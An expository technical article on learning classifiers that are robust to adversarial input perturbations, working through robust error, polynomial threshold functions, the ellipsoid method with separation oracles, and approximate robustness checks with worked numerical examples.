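# Approximate separation oracles for learning robust classifiers: from the factor in the robustness check to the bound on robust error

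## Robust error, linear constraints and the ellipsoid method

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, say by nudging every pixel of an image, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. A classifier is robust at an example if no alteration up to a fixed size does this. Every allowed alteration imposes its own condition on the classifier, and there are infinitely many around each example. A learning algorithm cannot list them all, so it needs a separate procedure that either confirms that a candidate classifier meets every condition or finds one that it breaks. For many classes of classifier this check is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can carry it out unless P = NP. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) showed that a check that is correct only up to a factor γ in the size of the alteration can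 replace the exact one, although the resulting guarantee covers only smaller alterations. The argument relies on the conditions being linear in the classifier's coefficients and on the ellipsoid method, an algorithm from the 1970s that can solve a system of linear inequalities without a full list of them.

### Robust error

Write a labelled example as a pair $(x,y)$, where $x$ is a vector of $n$ real numbers and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The perturbation radius δ is the largest change, measured in a stated norm, that the adversary may make to $x$. Awasthi and colleagues use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\|z\|_\infty=\max_i|z_i|$, so the adversary may move every coordinate by up to δ at once, and the inputs within reach form a cube around $x$. For a distribution $D$ over labelled examples, the δ-robust error of a classifier $f$ is

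$$\mathrm{err}_{\delta,D}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,f(x+z)\neq y\ \text{ for some } z \text{ with } \|z\|_\infty\le\delta\,\big].$$

At δ = 0, robust error is ordinary classification error. It cannot decrease as δ grows, since a larger cube contains the smaller one, so a bound at radius δ/γ is weaker than the same bound at radius δ.

A learner never has $D$ itself, only a sample $S$ of $m$ examples. The empirical robust error is the fraction of the sample on which the adversary can succeed:

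$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\delta,S}(f)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ \max_{\|z\|_\infty\le\delta}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i+z)\neq y_i\big].$$

Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) means choosing, from a fixed class $\mathcal F$ of classifiers, one that minimises this fraction. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, identifies RERM with adversarial training, in which practitioners fit a model to the training data together with perturbed copies of it.

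The distribution is robustly realisable if some $f^*$ in $\mathcal F$ has $\mathrm{err}_{\delta,D}(f^*)=0$. In that case $f^*$ also has zero empirical robust error on the sample (with probability 1), so RERM only has to find a classifier that satisfies all the conditions at once, rather than solve the combinatorial problem of minimising the number of failures. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, point out that without such an assumption even linear classifiers are computationally intractable to learn, even when there is no adversary and the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing.

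Realisability is still a strong assumption. The cubes around positive examples must not meet the cubes around negative ones, and the class must contain a classifier that passes between them. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case on strings of bits. A parity function labels a string by whether the sum of a certain subset of its bits is odd or even, so flipping any one bit of that subset flips the label. An adversary who can flip one bit therefore succeeds on every string, and the true labelling function has robust error 1 against its own labels. A NeurIPS reviewer of *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) raised a less contrived case. Decision lists (chains of if-then-else rules) over zeros and ones are linear classifiers, but their coefficients may have to grow exponentially along the chain,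 which puts the boundary extremely close to some inputs. The reviewer argued that the definition does not require a learner to handle decision lists, even for small δ.

### A wrong label and a changed prediction

Robust error compares $f(x+z)$ with the label $y$. Awasthi and colleagues instead call $x+z$ an adversarial example when $f(x+z)\neq f(x)$, regardless of the label. The two definitions can give very different results. A classifier that outputs $+1$ everywhere has no adversarial examples under the second definition, but it has robust error on every negative example. Conversely, if $f$ mislabels $x$ but classifies $x+z$ correctly, the second definition still counts $x+z$ as an adversarial example.

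Another NeurIPS reviewer raised this objection at length, and the area chair's NeurIPS decision (2019) made acceptance conditional on a clearer statement of the definition. The reviewer also had in mind comparing $f(x+z)$ with $c(x+z)$, the true label of the altered input, where $c$ is the true labelling function. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, had already sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare $f(x+z)$ with: $f(x)$ for "prediction change", $c(x)$ for "corrupted instance" and $c(x+z)$ for "error region". They found that the choice leads to significantly different bounds for conjunctions of bits under the uniform distribution. The reviewer noted that a changed prediction is a misclassification if $f$ labels $x$ correctly and the true label stays constant within the perturbation radius.

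The published reply addresses each condition. Realisability ensures that the correct label is constant, because some function in the class gives that label throughout every cube. The first condition holds because the learning algorithm always requires $f(x_i)=y_i$ on the training points, so if it finds that perturbing a training point changes the prediction, the new prediction is wrong. (The note explaining this prints the requirement on a robust classifier as $\mathrm{sgn}(g(x+z))\neq y$, which must be a misprint for $=y$.) The definitions therefore agree for classifiers that label the unperturbed point correctly, and realisability guarantees that such a classifier can also be robust. Realisability alone does not make the definitions agree for every classifier.

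Comparing a classifier's output with the given label is convenient for an algorithm because, as Gourdeau and colleagues note, it requires only the example and the classifier, whereas the error-region definition requires knowing the true function at points outside the sample. They nevertheless prefer the error-region definition on foundational grounds, and prove that under it no non-trivial class on bit strings is efficiently learnable for all distributions, even against an adversary who flips one bit. Their simplest example has two candidate true functions, "the label is bit 1" and "the label is bit 2", and a distribution on which the two bits are always equal. No sample lets a learner distinguish the candidates, but they disagree once one bit is flipped. Robust realisability at a radius of one bit excludes this distribution, because flipping the bit that determines either candidate's output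 makes that output differ from the given label. The positive results for the given-label definition depend considerably on that exclusion.

### Polynomial classifiers and linear constraints

A polynomial threshold function (PTF) is a classifier of the form $f(x)=\mathrm{sgn}(g(x))$, where $g$ is a polynomial and $\mathrm{sgn}(t)$ is $+1$ for $t\ge0$ and $-1$ otherwise. Degree 1 gives linear classifiers, whose boundary is a hyperplane. Degree 2 gives quadratic ones, whose boundary may be an ellipse or a hyperbola, for instance. In two variables a quadratic has six coefficients:

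$$g(x)=a_{11}x_1^2+a_{12}x_1x_2+a_{22}x_2^2+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+c.$$

Collect the coefficients in a vector $w=(a_{11},a_{12},a_{22},b_1,b_2,c)$ and the matching terms in a feature vector $\psi(x)=(x_1^2,\,x_1x_2,\,x_2^2,\,x_1,\,x_2,\,1)$. Then $g(x)=\langle w,\psi(x)\rangle$, an ordinary inner product. The same works for any degree $d$ in $n$ variables, with $N=\binom{n+d}{d}$ coefficients. (Awasthi and colleagues print $\binom{n+d-1}{d}$, which counts only the terms of degree exactly $d$ and would give three here.)

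Take the example $x=(1,2)$ with label $+1$, a perturbation radius of 0.1, and the classifier $g(x)=x_1^2+x_2^2-4.5$, which is positive outside a circle around the origin. At $x$ it gives $5-4.5=0.5$, so the label is right. The adversary now moves both coordinates down by 0.1, to $(0.9,1.9)$, where $g=0.81+3.61-4.5=-0.08$, and the label is wrong. The condition that this classifier breaks is

$$0.81\,a_{11}+1.71\,a_{12}+3.61\,a_{22}+0.9\,b_1+1.9\,b_2+c>0.$$

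The coefficients of the unknowns are the entries of $\psi(0.9,1.9)$. In general, for a fixed example and a fixed $z$, the requirement $y\,g(x+z)>0$ means $y\,\langle w,\psi(x+z)\rangle>0$, which is a linear inequality in $w$ whatever the degree of $g$.

The strict inequality is slightly stronger than the sgn convention requires, since under that convention a positive example can lie exactly on the boundary. On a finite sample, if $g$ is robustly correct, we can make every inequality strict by adding a small constant to $g$. This works because the cubes around the negative examples are closed and bounded, so $g$ is bounded away from zero on them.

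Now let $K$ be the set of all coefficient vectors that satisfy the inequalities for every training example and every allowed $z$. This set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The proof, which Montasser and colleagues give for linear classifiers, takes one line. If $w$ and $w'$ both lie in $K$ and $0\le\alpha\le1$, then

$$y\,\langle\alpha w+(1-\alpha)w',\psi(x+z)\rangle=\alpha\,y\,\langle w,\psi(x+z)\rangle+(1-\alpha)\,y\,\langle w',\psi(x+z)\rangle>0.$$

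$K$ is convex whatever the shape of the perturbation set, which could be a cube, a ball or the set of all small rotations of an image. It stays convex even if ψ maps that set to a complicated surface, in any number of dimensions.

When $w$ is fixed, $g(x+z)$ is a quadratic function of $z$, and finding the worst $z$ in the cube means optimising that quadratic, which is NP-hard in general. If $g$ is linear, the worst $z$ has a simple formula. The search for coefficients is therefore a convex problem in which testing whether a given vector is a solution is hard.

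### The ellipsoid method

A separation oracle for a convex set $K$ takes a point and either accepts it as lying in $K$ or returns a hyperplane with the point on one side and $K$ on the other. A robustness check can serve as one with little extra work. Suppose the check finds, for the current coefficients $w$, an example and a perturbation with $y\,\langle w,\psi(x+z)\rangle\le0$. Every vector in $K$ makes the same expression positive, so the vector $a=-y\,\psi(x+z)$ defines a hyperplane that separates $w$ from $K$. For example, the attack on the circle above yields the inequality with coefficients 0.81, 1.71 and so on, which rules out half of all coefficient vectors, including the circle's.

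The ellipsoid method turns such answers into a search. It keeps an ellipsoid that is certain to contain $K$, which Bubeck (2015), in *Convex Optimization*, writes as

$$E_t=\{w:(w-c_t)^\top H_t^{-1}(w-c_t)\le1\},$$

with centre $c_t$ and a positive definite matrix $H_t$ that fixes the axes. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Start with a ball of radius $R$ that contains $K$, so $c_0=0$ and $H_0=R^2I$.
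2. Query the oracle at the centre $c_t$. If the oracle accepts, stop, because $c_t$ is a solution.
3. Otherwise take the vector $a$ that the oracle returns. All of $K$ satisfies $a^\top(w-c_t)\le0$, so discard the half of the ellipsoid where this fails.
4. Enclose the remaining half in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it, and go back to step 2.

The new ellipsoid has a closed formula. Let $u=H_ta/\sqrt{a^\top H_ta}$, which is the vector from the centre to the point of the old ellipsoid that lies farthest in the direction of $a$. In $N$ dimensions, with $N\ge2$, the new centre and matrix satisfy

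$$c_{t+1}=c_t-\frac{u}{N+1},\qquad \Big(1-\frac{1}{N^2}\Big)H_{t+1}=H_t-\frac{2\,uu^\top}{N+1}.$$

For PTFs, the starting ball can be the unit ball. Multiplying $w$ by a positive number changes no label, so it is enough to search the part of $K$ inside that ball, with $R=1$. The first query is then $w=0$, which satisfies none of the strict inequalities, so any training example can provide the first cut. If that example is $(1,2)$ labelled $+1$, the centre moves a distance of $1/7$ in the direction of $\psi(1,2)=(1,2,4,1,2,1)$.

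Why does this make progress? Consider first the unit ball and a cut through its centre, with $a$ of length 1. Bubeck looks for an ellipsoid that touches the ball at the pole $-a$ and along the equator where the cut runs. Its centre lies at $-ta$ for some $t$ between 0 and ½, and each $t$ gives a different ellipsoid around the half-ball. The volume is smallest at $t=1/(N+1)$. The resulting ellipsoid is shorter than the ball along $a$, with a semi-axis of $N/(N+1)$, and slightly longer in all the other directions, with semi-axes of $N/\sqrt{N^2-1}$. The shortening outweighs the lengthening, and

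$$\mathrm{vol}(E_{t+1})\le e^{-1/(2N)}\,\mathrm{vol}(E_t).$$

The result carries over to every later step, because a linear change of coordinates and a shift turn any ellipsoid into the unit ball and preserve ratios of volume. For the quadratic in two variables, with $N=6$, the new ellipsoid has semi-axes of 0.857 in one direction and 1.014 in the other five. Its volume is 0.9197 times that of the previous ellipsoid, just under the general bound of 0.9200. Each cut removes half the ellipsoid, but the volume falls by only about 8% per step because the next ellipsoid must enclose the remaining half and also covers some space outside it.

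Suppose that the part of $K$ inside the starting ball, which has radius $R$, contains a ball of radius $r$. The ellipsoid always contains this smaller ball, so its volume cannot fall below $(r/R)^N$ times the volume of the starting ball. After $t$ unsuccessful steps we therefore have $e^{-t/(2N)}\ge(r/R)^N$, so the method finds a point of $K$ within about $2N^2\log(R/r)$ steps. With $N=6$ and $R/r=1000$, this is about 500 steps. The bound depends only logarithmically on $r$, so increasing $R/r$ from a thousand to a million only doubles the number of steps.

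In robust learning, $K$ has positive volume whenever it is not empty. A coefficient vector that satisfies all the strict inequalities on the closed cubes around a finite sample satisfies them with some margin, so all vectors close enough to it satisfy them too. How close they must be depends on the margin, which nobody knows in advance. A run that ends without a solution therefore does not prove that $K$ is empty. It bounds the volume of $K$ from above, and, as *Vanishing Ideals and the Computational Tractability of Sum-of-Squares over Boolean Domains* (2026) stresses, a non-empty set can be small enough to satisfy such a bound. To conclude that no robust classifier exists, one also needs a lower bound on the volume of a non-empty $K$. Montasser and colleagues derive this lower bound from a bound $b$ on the number of bits needed to write down the data and the solutions, and state the number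 of oracle calls as $O(N^2b)$.

The number of steps does not depend on the number of constraints. Between steps the method stores only the centre and the matrix, which take 27 numbers for the two-variable quadratic, and it needs only one violated inequality at a time. *On finding exact solutions of linear programs in the oracle model* (Dadush, Végh and Zambelli, 2026) traces this use of the method to Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver, who extended Khachiyan's 1979 polynomial-time algorithm for explicitly listed linear programs. These three were motivated by problems such as matching and network design, where the list of constraints is exponentially long but a violated one is easy to find. The same argument applies in robust learning, where the list is infinite.

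Bubeck remarks that the ellipsoid method is almost never used in practice, essentially because the volume shrinks at close to the guaranteed rate even on easy problems. Later cutting-plane methods need fewer queries. Dadush and colleagues cite one that finds a point of $K$ with $O(N\log(NR/r))$ oracle calls, which is the best possible order of growth. However, these methods make the same kind of query, so a faster one reduces the number of robustness checks but not the computation each check requires.

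## Linear classifiers: when the worst perturbation can be found exactly

For a linear classifier, the signs of the weights give the worst perturbation in a cube, whereas finding it for a quadratic classifier is NP-hard. The robustness check for linear classifiers is therefore exact, so the learned classifier keeps the full radius δ. Montasser and colleagues worked out the linear case for sets of perturbations other than cubes and balls.

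### The worst perturbation and the dual norm

Write a linear classifier as $f(x)=\mathrm{sgn}(\langle w,x\rangle+c)$, where $w$ now holds only the $n$ weights and $c$ is the constant term. Call $\langle w,x\rangle+c$ the score. A perturbation $z$ changes the score by $\langle w,z\rangle$, whatever $x$ is. In the maximum norm the adversary sets each coordinate separately, so the best attack on a label $y$ gives every $z_i$ the size δ and the sign opposite to that of $yw_i$. Coordinate $i$ then takes $\delta|w_i|$ off the signed score, and

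$$\min_{\|z\|_\infty\le\delta}y\big(\langle w,x+z\rangle+c\big)=y\big(\langle w,x\rangle+c\big)-\delta\sum_{i=1}^n|w_i|.$$

Awasthi and colleagues state this as a deterministic algorithm that finds an adversarial example in linear time whenever one exists (their Claim 4.2).

For any other norm, the dual norm takes the place of the sum:

$$\|w\|_*=\max\{\langle w,u\rangle:\|u\|\le1\},\qquad \min_{\|z\|\le\delta}y\big(\langle w,x+z\rangle+c\big)=y\big(\langle w,x\rangle+c\big)-\delta\|w\|_*.$$

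The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the worst perturbation points directly toward the boundary. If the adversary's budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, because the adversary does best by changing only the coordinate with that weight. The choice of norm matters a lot in high dimensions. For example, a classifier for 28-by-28 images might have 784 equal weights, one per pixel, scaled to Euclidean length 1. An adversary with a Euclidean budget of δ can lower the score by δ, while one who can change every pixel by δ can lower it by 28δ.

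Dividing the formula by $\|w\|_*$ shows its geometric meaning. The ratio $|\langle w,x\rangle+c|/\|w\|_*$ is the distance from $x$ to the boundary in the adversary's norm, so a linear classifier is robust at an example exactly when it labels the example correctly with a margin of more than δ. Montasser and colleagues use this equivalence for data with random label noise, where they learn a large-margin classifier instead of solving the robust problem directly. The formula is still routinely used. For example, *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) uses the Euclidean version to simplify the robust loss before analysing how stochastic gradient descent behaves on it.

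### Two examples and two cuts

A small case shows how the formula is used in the ellipsoid method. Let the training set be $(1,1)$ with label $+1$ and $(-2,1)$ with label $-1$, let δ be 0.4 in the maximum norm, and fix $c=0$ so that only $w_1$ and $w_2$ are unknown. The search starts from the unit disc, and the second example, unperturbed, gives the first cut, $2w_1-w_2>0$. The update formula moves the centre to $(0.298,-0.149)$, which gives the same classifier as $w=(2,-1)$.

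This classifier labels both examples correctly, with scores of 1 and −5. Its absolute weights sum to 3, so the adversary can shift a score by $0.4\times3=1.2$. The negative example survives. The positive one does not, since $1-1.2=-0.2$. The sign rule gives $z=(-0.4,0.4)$, which moves $(1,1)$ to $(0.6,1.4)$, and indeed $2(0.6)-1.4=-0.2$. Every robust classifier must therefore satisfy an inequality that $(2,-1)$ breaks:

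$$0.6\,w_1+1.4\,w_2>0.$$

Cutting the ellipse along this line moves the centre to $(0.463,0.198)$. The scores are now 0.662 and −0.728, and the adversary can shift each by at most 0.265, so both examples pass and the search ends after two cuts.

In this example we can also write down the whole set $K$ of robust classifiers. Without an adversary, the weight vectors that label both points correctly have $w_1>0$ and a ratio $w_2/w_1$ between −1 and 2. With δ = 0.4, the ratio must lie between −3/7 and 8/7. The classifier $(2,-1)$ has ratio −1/2, so it is just outside $K$. The second cut runs exactly along the edge of $K$ at −3/7. Whether $(2,-1)$ is robust also depends on the norm. Against a Euclidean adversary of the same radius, it would pass, because it would lose at most $0.4\sqrt5\approx0.89$ of its margin of 1 at $(1,1)$.

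### Learning at the full radius

Awasthi and colleagues conclude (Corollary 5.4) that linear classifiers are "optimally robustly learnable", meaning γ-approximately robustly learnable with γ = 1. If some linear classifier has zero robust error at radius δ, a polynomial-time algorithm finds one with small robust error at the same radius. The corollary follows from the linear-time check and the fact that sums and shifts of linear functions are linear. Awasthi and colleagues state it for the maximum norm and remark that the general theorem behind it extends to other $\ell_p$ norms.

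The ellipsoid method is more machinery than this case needs. The formula replaces the infinitely many constraints around each example by a single one, $y_i(\langle w,x_i\rangle+c)>\delta\|w\|_*$, which is convex in the unknowns. For the maximum norm it even turns into an ordinary linear program. Add variables $t_1,\dots,t_n$ and require

$$-t_j\le w_j\le t_j,\qquad y_i\big(\langle w,x_i\rangle+c\big)\ \ge\ 1+\delta\sum_{j=1}^n t_j.$$

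The 1 only fixes the scale of $w$. The program has $2n+1$ unknowns and $m+2n$ inequalities, and any standard solver will do.

In practice people usually minimise a smooth loss instead. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) start from the average of $h(y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\delta\|w\|_*)$, where $h(s)=\log(1+e^{-s})$ is the logistic loss. Since $h$ decreases as $s$ grows, the perturbation that minimises the signed score also maximises the loss. The dual norm can have kinks (the sum of absolute weights has one wherever a weight is zero), which slow gradient methods down. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore replace $\delta\|w\|_*$ with a variable constrained to be at least as large, and project back onto the set that satisfies this constraint after every step. The optimisation error then falls in proportion to $1/k$ after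 $k$ steps, or $1/k^2$ with acceleration, compared with $1/\sqrt k$ for plain gradient descent on the worst-case examples. They report a larger practical gain for the regression version. On whole-genome data from 504 lines of wheat, their solver took less than five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not converged after a day.

Making the logistic loss small enough also solves the robust classification problem. Each term $h$ is below $\log 2$ exactly when its argument is positive, so if the average loss is below $(\log 2)/m$, every training example is robustly correct. This is achievable on robustly realisable data, because scaling up a robust $w$ drives every term to zero.

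An exact check helps much less when the data are not robustly realisable. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, treat this case for Euclidean perturbations. "Halfspace" is the usual name for a linear classifier in this literature. They have to assume that the inputs come from a well-behaved family of distributions that includes the Gaussian, and their algorithm takes time $n^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ to come within $O(\varepsilon)$ of the best halfspace's error. It outputs a combination of polynomial threshold functions rather than a halfspace, and it smooths these functions by testing how often random noise flips their labels.

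### Perturbation sets without a formula

Some adversaries are not limited by a norm budget. Let $\mathcal U(x)$ be the set of inputs that an adversary can substitute for $x$, such as all small rotations of an image or all points that satisfy a system of inequalities. There may be no formula for the worst member of this set. Montasser and colleagues require only a separation oracle for $\mathcal U(x)$, which is usually easy to supply. For the cube of radius 0.4 around $(1,1)$, the oracle checks whether either coordinate is outside the range 0.6 to 1.4. Given $(0.5,1.2)$, it returns the line on which the first coordinate is 0.6.

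This oracle works in the space of inputs, but the search for a classifier needs an oracle in the space of weights. Two lemmas connect these oracles, starting with the case where $\mathcal U(x)$ is convex. The lemmas omit the constant term, but adding an input coordinate that always equals 1 restores it.

Their Lemma 3.9 turns the separation oracle into a robustness check. Fix $w$ and an example $(x,y)$, and let $M=\{v:y\langle w,v\rangle\le0\}$ be the set of points that $w$ labels wrongly. An attack is a point in both $\mathcal U(x)$ and $M$. Both sets are convex, so their intersection is too, and the ellipsoid method can search it. Each centre $v$ falls into one of three cases.

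1. If $v$ lies outside $\mathcal U(x)$, the oracle supplies the cut.
2. If $v$ lies in $\mathcal U(x)$ but $w$ labels it correctly, the vector $yw$ supplies the cut, since $y\langle w,\cdot\rangle$ is positive at $v$ and at most zero on all of $M$.
3. Otherwise $v$ is a successful attack, and the check returns it.

If the intersection is empty, the method should eventually report that $w$ is robust at $x$. It is again difficult to tell a very small set from an empty one, because the boundary of the classifier may touch $\mathcal U(x)$ only at a corner, and the intersection is then a single point with no volume. Montasser and colleagues again rely on the bound $b$ on bit length. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (Lee, Sidford and Vempala, 2017) instead follows the convention of Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver, in which every oracle may be wrong by a small additive amount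 near the boundary. In its list of standard oracles, the robustness check corresponds to a "violation oracle", which either confirms that a linear function stays below a threshold on a convex set or finds a point in the set where the function reaches or nearly reaches the threshold.

Lemma 3.8 uses the robustness check to find the weights. To test a candidate $w$, we run the check on each of the $m$ training examples in turn. If the check finds an attack $v_i\in\mathcal U(x_i)$, the cut is $-y_iv_i$, as $-(0.6,1.4)$ was in the example above. If all $m$ checks pass, $w$ is a solution.

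Together the lemmas give Theorem 3.5: on robustly realisable data, given a separation oracle for $\mathcal U$ that runs in time polynomial in $n$ and $b$, RERM takes time polynomial in $m$, $n$ and $b$. The algorithm is one ellipsoid method inside another. The outer one makes $O(n^2b)$ queries, each query runs up to $m$ checks, and each check makes another $O(n^2b)$ calls to the oracle for $\mathcal U$. The total is about $mn^4b^2$ calls if we ignore any growth in the length of the intermediate numbers, so the theorem shows that RERM is feasible in principle, but the algorithm is impractical. Robustness does not introduce the dependence on $b$. As Montasser and colleagues point out, learning a halfspace with no adversary has it too, unless someone finds a linear programming algorithm whose number of steps does not depend on the size of the numbers.

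### Convex hulls and feature maps

Lemma 3.9 needed $\mathcal U(x)$ to be convex, and the set of all rotations of an image certainly is not. For linear classifiers this does no harm. Suppose $y\langle w,v\rangle>0$ for every $v$ in $\mathcal U(x)$. A point of the convex hull is a weighted average $\sum_k\alpha_kv_k$ of points of $\mathcal U(x)$, and

$$y\Big\langle w,\sum_k\alpha_kv_k\Big\rangle=\sum_k\alpha_k\,y\langle w,v_k\rangle>0.$$

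So a classifier that classifies every point of $\mathcal U(x)$ correctly does the same for every point of its hull. The converse holds because the hull contains $\mathcal U(x)$. The two sets therefore impose the same requirement on $w$, and a separation oracle for the hull is enough. The check may return a point of the hull that the adversary cannot reach, but the resulting cut is still valid because no robust classifier gets that point wrong. The returned point is an average of points in $\mathcal U(x)$, at least one of which must also be a successful attack.

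The argument depends on the classifier being linear. The circle classifier $x_1^2+x_2^2-4.5$ is positive at $(2.2,0)$ and $(-2.2,0)$ but negative at their midpoint, so an adversary who could also reach the midpoint would be strictly stronger than one limited to those two points.

A quadratic classifier is nevertheless linear in its features, so one can take the hull in feature space. Consider quadratics in a single variable, with feature vector $(x^2,x,1)$, and an adversary who can move $x=1$ anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. If we omit the constant feature, the reachable points $(x^2,x)$ form an arc of a parabola from $(0.25,0.5)$ to $(2.25,1.5)$. The hull adds the region between the arc and its chord, including points such as $(1.25,1)$ that are not the feature vector of any input. Giving the adversary this point doesn't help, because the quadratic $ax^2+bx+c$ takes the value $1.25a+b+c$ there,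 which is the average of its values at 0.5 and 1.5.

The general result is Theorem 3.5 of Montasser and colleagues. For any feature map $\psi$ that is efficient to compute, it solves RERM over classifiers of the form $\mathrm{sgn}(\langle w,\psi(x)\rangle)$, given a separation oracle for the convex hull of $\psi(\mathcal U(x))$. Formally this covers polynomial threshold functions of every degree, but the oracle may be hard to build. For quadratics in one variable, the hull is a simple planar region. With $n$ variables and a cube of perturbations, a quadratic is a linear function of the features, so its maximum over the hull equals its maximum over the cube. An efficient separation oracle for the hull would therefore let us maximise any quadratic over the cube, which is NP-hard. So the theorem does not make quadratic classifiers easy to learn robustly, but it shows that the difficulty lies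 entirely in the oracle for the perturbed features.

### From the robust loss back to an oracle

Theorem 3.10 of Montasser and colleagues partly answers whether a learner can use something weaker than a separation oracle. It shows that any procedure that evaluates the robust loss of any halfspace at any example in polynomial time can be turned into an approximate separation oracle for $\mathcal U(x)$. The procedure returns only a single bit, 1 if some point of $\mathcal U(x)$ gets the wrong label and 0 if none does, and need not reveal the point. Given a point and a tolerance $\tau>0$, the resulting oracle either confirms that the point lies within Euclidean distance $\tau$ of $\mathcal U(x)$ or returns a separating hyperplane. Its running time is polynomial in $n$, $b$, $\log(1/\tau)$ and $\log R$, where $R$ is the radius of a ball around the origin that contains $\mathcal U(x)$. The tolerance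 $\tau$ is an additive error, unlike the factor $\gamma$.

In the proof, we look for the hyperplane among the classifiers themselves. Fix $x$ and a query point $v$, and let $C$ be the set of halfspaces $(w,c)$ that give every point of $\mathcal U(x)$ a positive score. Evaluating the robust loss at $x$ with label $+1$ shows whether a given halfspace belongs to $C$, but this membership test doesn't provide the cuts that the ellipsoid method requires.

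Lee and colleagues supply the missing step by building an approximate separation oracle for a convex set, using a number of membership tests nearly linear in the dimension. Given a point well inside the set and a query point $q$ outside it, the algorithm uses binary search to find how far it can move from any starting point $p$ near the inner point, in the direction of $q$, before leaving the set. The negative of this distance is a convex function of $p$. The algorithm estimates the function's slope from differences at randomly chosen nearby points, and this slope gives the direction of a hyperplane that separates $q$ from the set, up to a small error. Because the method is randomised, the oracle in Theorem 3.10 also has a small failure probability, which is missing from the theorem's statement.

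Using these cuts, the ellipsoid method searches $C$ for a halfspace whose score at $v$ is at most $-\tau/2$. If $v$ is more than $\tau$ away from $\mathcal U(x)$, such a halfspace exists, because we can choose a unit vector $w$ across the gap and place the boundary so that $v$ scores exactly $-\tau/2$ and all of $\mathcal U(x)$ scores above $\tau/2$. Because the cuts are approximate, the search may return a halfspace slightly outside $C$, but setting their error to $\tau/(4R)$ keeps the scores on $\mathcal U(x)$ above $-\tau/2$, so the hyperplane separates $v$ from $\mathcal U(x)$. If the search finds nothing, $v$ is within $\tau$ of $\mathcal U(x)$.

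The constant term is essential here. If $\mathcal U(x)$ contains $(1,1)$ and the query is $(2,2)$, every halfspace through the origin gives both points the same label, so no information about these halfspaces could separate them. The constant term also provides the point well inside $C$ that the method of Lee and colleagues requires. A halfspace with $w=0$ and $c>0$ labels everything positive, and it still labels all of $\mathcal U(x)$ positive after a small change in its weights.

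Montasser and colleagues describe their results as necessary and sufficient conditions for learning halfspaces robustly and efficiently. Theorem 3.10 supports a narrower claim, because it assumes a procedure that evaluates the loss of every halfspace, and a learner need not be able to do that. A learner could guard against a simpler set that contains $\mathcal U(x)$, such as a ball, and would succeed whenever the data had a large enough margin. It could also be improper and never evaluate a halfspace. The theorem does not show that every efficient robust learner yields a separation oracle, and I know of no reason in the proof to expect this.

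In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) study when any algorithm, however slow, can learn robustly. They prove that being able to compute the robust loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for robust learnability. This is some evidence that learning can be possible without evaluating the loss, and the reverse, but it does not settle the polynomial-time question for halfspaces, because their classes are defined on the natural numbers and are unrelated to halfspaces. Even for evaluating the loss, the two directions are not exact converses, because Theorem 3.5 assumes an exact oracle for $\mathcal U$ and Theorem 3.10 gives one with an additive error.

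## What the approximation factor of a robustness check means

Since the exact check is NP-hard for quadratic classifiers, Awasthi and colleagues make the task easier by letting the search go outside the cube of allowed perturbations. Their check looks for error-causing perturbations of size up to γδ, but if it finds none, it guarantees only that no perturbation of size up to δ causes an error. The approximation factor γ is at least 1, and the check is exact when γ = 1.

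### From an optimiser to a check

Fix a classifier $\mathrm{sgn}(f)$ and a labelled example $(x,y)$, and let $g(z)=-y\,f(x+z)$. This is a polynomial in $z$, and it is positive when the perturbation $z$ puts the example on the wrong side of the boundary. Suppose we have an algorithm that takes any such polynomial and returns a point $\hat z$ with

$$g(\hat z)\ \ge\ \max_{\|z\|_\infty\le\delta}g(z)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\hat z\|_\infty\le\gamma\delta.$$

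The point $\hat z$ does at least as well as the best point of the cube, but it may lie outside the cube. This is a $(1,\gamma)$-bicriteria approximation. Proposition 4.1 of Awasthi and colleagues turns the algorithm into a check that either returns a perturbation of size at most γδ that causes an error or certifies that no perturbation of size at most δ does.

The proof only has to look at the sign of $g(\hat z)$. If $g(\hat z)\ge0$, then $y\,f(x+\hat z)\le0$, so $\hat z$ breaks one of the strict inequalities that a robust classifier must satisfy, and the check returns it. If $g(\hat z)<0$, then every $z$ in the cube of radius δ has $g(z)\le g(\hat z)<0$, so none of them causes an error, and the check issues its certificate. (The published proof leaves out the case $g(\hat z)=0$. Counting it as an error matches the strict inequalities used in the ellipsoid search.)

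Although the proof uses only the sign and not the full maximum, Awasthi and colleagues point out that a check that handles every classifier in the class is already an optimiser, because the constant term of the polynomial can be arbitrary. We can therefore run the check on $g-t$ for different constants $t$. Each run either returns a point where $g$ is at least $t$, or certifies that the maximum over the cube is below $t$. Bisecting on $t$ then gives a point of size at most γδ whose value is as close as we like to the maximum over the cube, or above it.

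### What the check may answer

Let $r$ be the distance, in the adversary's norm, from $x$ to the nearest point that the classifier mislabels. The guarantee allows either answer from the check only when $r$ lies between δ and γδ.

| Distance to the nearest error | Answer |
|---|---|
| $r\le\delta$ | a perturbation, of any size up to γδ |
| $\delta<r\le\gamma\delta$ | either a perturbation or a certificate |
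| $r>\gamma\delta$ | a certificate |

In the top row a certificate would be false, and in the bottom row there is no perturbation to return. In the middle row either answer is correct, because no error exists within δ but one exists within γδ. A rejected classifier may therefore be perfectly robust at radius δ. The returned perturbation may also be larger than necessary, with size close to γδ even when an error lies well inside δ.

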